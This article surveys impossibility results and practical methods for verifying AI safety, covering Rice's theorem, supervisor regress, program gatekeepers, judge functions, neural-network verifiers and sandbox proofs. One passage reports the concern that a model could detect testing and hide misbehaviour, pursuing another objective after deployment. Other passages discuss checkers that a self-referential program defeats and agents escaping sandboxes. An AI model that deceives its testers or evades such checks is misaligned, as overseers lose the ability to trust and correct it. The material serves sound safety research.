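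This argument needs structures of unlimited size, because a program may run for any number of steps before it halts. If we allow at most a million objects, there are only finitely many structures, and we could in principle check them all. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a machine of fixed size, or to all machines up to some size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any one fixed structure, but replies that the guarantee must also cover whatever a self-modifying AI turns into next. If the AI's memory has a fixed limit, however, every later version is subject to the same limit, so the theorem matters only if the system could keep acquiring memory indefinitely.

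Checking every case may still be impractical. The paper's example is chess, which has finitely many positions, but about 10^44. The paper also argues that checking even a fixed structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which means, roughly, that no known method stays fast as the specifications grow longer. This is a serious practical obstacle to a general-purpose checker, but it doesn't show that any particular system is hard to check against a particular specification.

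The second half of the paper is about whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that the next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour. Under this assumption, the property "the next version will be safe if and only if this one is" is semantic. If some programs have it and others lack it, Rice's theorem makes it undecidable. The paper's proof treats a program that never answers as unsafe, so it does not cover simple prohibitions, but the same reasoning works for them.

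The paper concludes from this that we can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. That doesn't follow. A system could return 1 on every input in its first version, 4 in its second, 9 in its third, and so on through the squares. Its behaviour changes with every version, but if the rule is that it must always answer and never return 7, a one-line proof covers all of them, because 7 is not a square. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only a method that could judge every self-modifying system.

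The paper treats supervision by a second AI the same way, arguing that a supervisor must be at least as powerful as the system it supervises and so would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. A supervisor might need that much power if it had to work out for itself what any program would do, but a proof checker doesn't, because the supervised system searches for the proof.

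## The argument that particular AI systems can still be certified

The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues attracted wide press coverage when its journal version appeared in 2021. That February, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the proof but argues that it matters little in practice, because engineers verify programs they have chosen, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, anyone can predict the behaviour of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops.

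Alfonseca and colleagues also assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines but can still solve the problems people care about. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for a reason.

This answers the mathematical argument, but many AI agents now write and run programs as part of their work, often in Turing-complete languages. Preventing this would make them much less useful. A developer can instead put a checker between the agent and the computer to decide which of the agent's programs may run.

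### Which programs a checker must admit

Pérez-Acle's impossibility results are about a gatekeeper of this kind that must admit every safe program. A real gatekeeper only has to admit the programs that people need. It can do this with a set that contains all of those programs, no unsafe ones, and possibly some other safe ones. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when such a set exists and is decidable. If the gatekeeper is allowed to never reach a verdict on some programs, a confirmable set is enough.

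For example, if people only need programs that load a number and return it, a verifier can recognise these from their text and reject everything else. The eBPF verifier in Linux does the same for a much more useful set of programs. But no procedure can accept every safe program without also accepting some unsafe ones.

A simple set of approved programs can leave out many safe ones. Pérez-Acle examined every machine with three, four or five internal states in a small model where exact answers are available. A rule that admitted only machines containing no forbidden operation would admit 71.9 percent of the safe three-state machines, but only 47.3 percent of the safe five-state ones. Better analysis would admit more. How much anyone loses depends on which programs they need, which is outside the scope of the theorem.

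Pérez-Acle also advises people who write rules for agents to require a visible action where they can, such as writing to an audit log before changing any file. A finite record can show that a program has done this, but not that it will never do something else. Such rules can't replace prohibitions, because a program can write to the log and then do harm.

### Building from proven parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems so that nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary system has the required property. Designers would start with a few models that provably have the property and combine them only by operations that provably preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, however large it grows. A journal version appeared as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence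 alignment* (2025).

The operations that combine programs have to preserve the property. Suppose two programs never output 7. If we feed the output of the first into the second, the combination never outputs 7 either. But if we add their outputs together, the result may be 7, because the first may return 3 and the second 4. Harmlessness is difficult in the same way, because two harmless components can do harm together.

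Melo and colleagues conclude that a guarantee should come from a system's architecture and not from an attempt to align an arbitrary model afterwards. Designing and verifying together is good engineering practice, but Rice's theorem doesn't show that checking a finished system is hopeless. Whether a program has a semantic property doesn't depend on when it was written or who wrote it. The theorem also applies to the property "adds two numbers", and we can still check a finished calculator.

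A program's designer has the advantage of knowing why it should work, and that explanation is often most of a proof. Training a neural network produces a very large collection of numbers with no such explanation. This makes the network hard to verify, but the difficulty is unrelated to undecidability. The network also has a regular structure that a verifier can exploit.

### Judging each output

The second part of the proposal uses a judge function and needs no analysis of the model. The judge takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system instead returns a standard output that the judge accepts. If the model and the judge always halt, the system returns only outputs that the judge accepts.

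Melo and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The estimate should lie between 0 and 1, so the system changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The output is always a valid probability, but it may be wrong. To reject wrong answers, the judge would have to recognise cats itself. A judge for "harms nobody" would have to predict what people will do with an answer. Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

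Running the model in a loop creates another difficulty. A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers make sure it halts by limiting the number of tokens. But an agent calls the model repeatedly, possibly forever, and a judge that checks each output separately can miss harm that builds up over several. For example, ten messages might each seem harmless but together explain how to make a weapon. The judge therefore has to check the whole run, and developers have to make sure the run ends.

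Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They mention a limit of about 2^80 steps and a set of about 32 final states, which is small enough for specialists to examine one by one.

### Why halting is not enough

The 2024 version claims that if we can decide whether such systems halt, we can also decide their other nontrivial properties, including alignment. This is false without a further condition. Even among programs that always halt, no algorithm can decide which ones ever output 7. For any program P, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs 7 exactly when P has halted by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether it ever outputs 7 would also decide whether P halts. If the judge rejects only the output 7, no algorithm can decide which of these programs are aligned.

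The missing condition is a limit on the inputs. If a program always halts and its inputs have at most L bits, we can run it on all of them and check every output. Melo and colleagues' main example, a neural network with inputs of a fixed size, meets this condition. A counter with the same limit for every input also works, because the program can read only a limited amount of input before the counter stops it. In the counterexample, however, the running time grows with n.

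Real systems can meet these conditions, since developers can limit both input length and the number of steps. The question is then decidable, but answering it may take far too long. For example, a language model with 100,000 possible tokens has 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

### The cost of always being right

Pérez-Acle's time-limit theorem shows that reasoning about the code instead of trying every case can't always help a checker, even for a single input. Suppose a checker D decides, for any program and any number T, whether the program performs a forbidden operation within its first T steps. D could do this by running the program for T steps, but we want it to be much faster.

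Now write a program d that does the following:

1. Run D on the text of d and the limit T.
2. If D returns "safe", perform the forbidden operation. If D returns "unsafe", stop.

If D finishes early enough for d to reach its second step within the limit, D is wrong about d. A checker that is always right must therefore run for about T steps on d, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another. Making T larger hardly lengthens d, because T is written in d's text as digits. A program d of a few hundred characters is enough to make the checker run for a trillion steps.

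A computer with m bits of memory can be in 2^m states, so by the same argument a checker that is always right about programs of that size needs about 2^m steps. Pérez-Acle shows that such a checker also needs at least m bits of memory, minus an amount that depends on the length of its own code. Melo and colleagues see an endless regress here, in which checking each computer takes a larger one, which then needs checking too. But the regress applies only to a checker that must be right about every program of a given size. Someone who wants to verify one program can use a checker that sometimes gives no verdict. Gumbau Mezquita's result about finite machines also allows such a checker, because it rules out only a method that is infallible, complete and tractable all at once.

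We can also run the program in isolation, without predicting its behaviour, and stop it if it attempts the forbidden operation. In the worst case, this takes no more computation than a check that is always right, apart from a constant factor. It works for an operation such as deleting a file, which the computer can recognise and block, but not for an answer that does harm only after somebody acts on it.

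### What happens with random programs

The program d is designed to defeat its checker, so Pérez-Acle also tested how often ordinary programs cause problems for a checker. The experiment used 2.2 million random programs for a very simple computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 percent were unsafe, meaning they eventually performed a forbidden operation. A test then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if it had not performed a forbidden operation by then.

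With an 8-step limit, the test missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30.2 percent of those of length 24. Raising the limit to 16 steps cut the misses at length 24 to 2.9 percent, and raising it to 32 cut them to 0.2 percent. With 64 steps, the test missed only two programs across all lengths, and with 128 or more it missed none. At each length, at least half of the unsafe programs did the forbidden thing within their first six steps.

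Longer tests did not help with every rule. For the rule that a program's published report must not depend on a secret, the test kept rejecting up to 0.37 percent of compliant programs, however long it ran. These programs published the same endless report for both secrets but at different speeds, so the two versions never matched when the test stopped.

The results support CSER's remark that it takes deliberate effort to write a program nobody can predict. But as Pérez-Acle acknowledges, they provide little evidence about trained AI models. Each program was a list of at most 24 randomly chosen instructions, whereas training selects a model for how it behaves. The safety test also used only one input per program, so it didn't measure the chance of missing a fault that appears only on rare inputs.

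Melo and colleagues describe the concern that a large model could pursue the intended objective during training and a different one after deployment. If a model can tell when it is being tested, it may hide its misbehaviour in every test, like a program written to deceive its checker. Training might produce such a model without anyone intending it.

### Verifying neural networks

A verifier for neural networks tries to cover all the inputs in some range at once. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it then passes on the sum if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Here is a network with two such units, where x can be any number from −1 to 1:

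```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
output = a + b
```

Suppose we want to prove that the output is never above 1.5. Abstract interpretation with intervals gives a range of 0 to 1 for both a and b, and so 0 to 2 for the output, which is too wide to prove the bound. The true maximum is 1, because a and b are never both positive, but the intervals don't include this information.

The verifier can split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then b is 0 and the output is between 0 and 1. If x is below 0, then a is 0 and the output is also between 0 and 1. This proves the claim. But every unit that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could have up to 2^300 cases. Verifiers try to rule out most of them without examining them, and split only where the intervals are too wide.

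In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a method of this kind to prove properties of 300-unit networks developed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow. Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights. They usually prove that small changes to one picture won't change the network's answer, which covers a huge number of inputs but doesn't extend to other pictures.

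Language models are harder to verify. They are much larger, and their architecture, the transformer, multiplies computed values by one another, so splitting on which units are active no longer leaves a simple sum. In 2024 Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange proved that it is undecidable whether a given transformer accepts any input at all, for an idealised kind of transformer that theorists often study. With fixed-size numbers, as in real computers, the question becomes decidable, but in some settings no method can stay fast as the problem grows. These are again worst-case results, and a particular transformer could be easier.

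*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on how to certify AI systems, says that the best models lack adequate safety guarantees and sometimes make mistakes even on simple problems. To certify such a model, we would have to verify a network much larger than the collision-avoidance ones. We would also have to state what we want to prove about it, which is harder for a ban on harmful advice than for a bound on a number.

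### Verifying the software around a model

The software that runs a language model is a more promising target because it is ordinary code with an exactly defined main task. The mathematics of a transformer defines how to compute the next token from the weights and the preceding tokens, and it can serve as the software's specification. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL that aims to build such software with computer-checked proofs. Several customers' requests often share one chip, and a flaw in the software could expose one customer's data to another or shut down a service that many people rely on.

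A proof of this kind would show that the software runs the model correctly, whether or not the model itself is safe.

Proofs about the surrounding software can still establish limits on what an unsafe model can do. Suppose an agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet. Proving that the agent cannot escape the sandbox doesn't require defining harm or analyzing the model's weights. The proof must cover every program the agent might write, but it can rely on the sandbox's code without predicting what any of those programs will do.

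*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It acknowledges that verification can't remove every risk, but argues that securing the parts we can define formally would leave AI agents far fewer weaknesses to exploit. However, a sandbox doesn't prevent harm from outputs that people release from it.

### Choosing what to prove

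*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the developer of a software-testing library, distinguishes the property we want, the specification that describes it, the code that implements the specification, and the real world where the code runs. Something can go wrong between any two of these.

Engineers building a delivery drone that must never injure anyone might specify that it stays at least five metres from every person, and then prove that its code steers away whenever the sensors detect someone closer than that. The proof connects the code to the specification, but it doesn't show that five metres is enough if a propeller breaks, or that the camera will detect a child in the shade. The engineers could add assumptions about propellers and cameras to the specification, but someone would still have to check whether they are true.

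*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that today's drones do not come with proofs that they can't crash or cause harm. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so if they were close to practical, we would expect to know of several examples. This argument has become weaker for properties of code, now that AI systems can write long proofs in weeks. It is still strong for proofs that a drone won't injure anyone, because writing proofs faster doesn't help engineers predict how a damaged propeller will behave or where a child will run.
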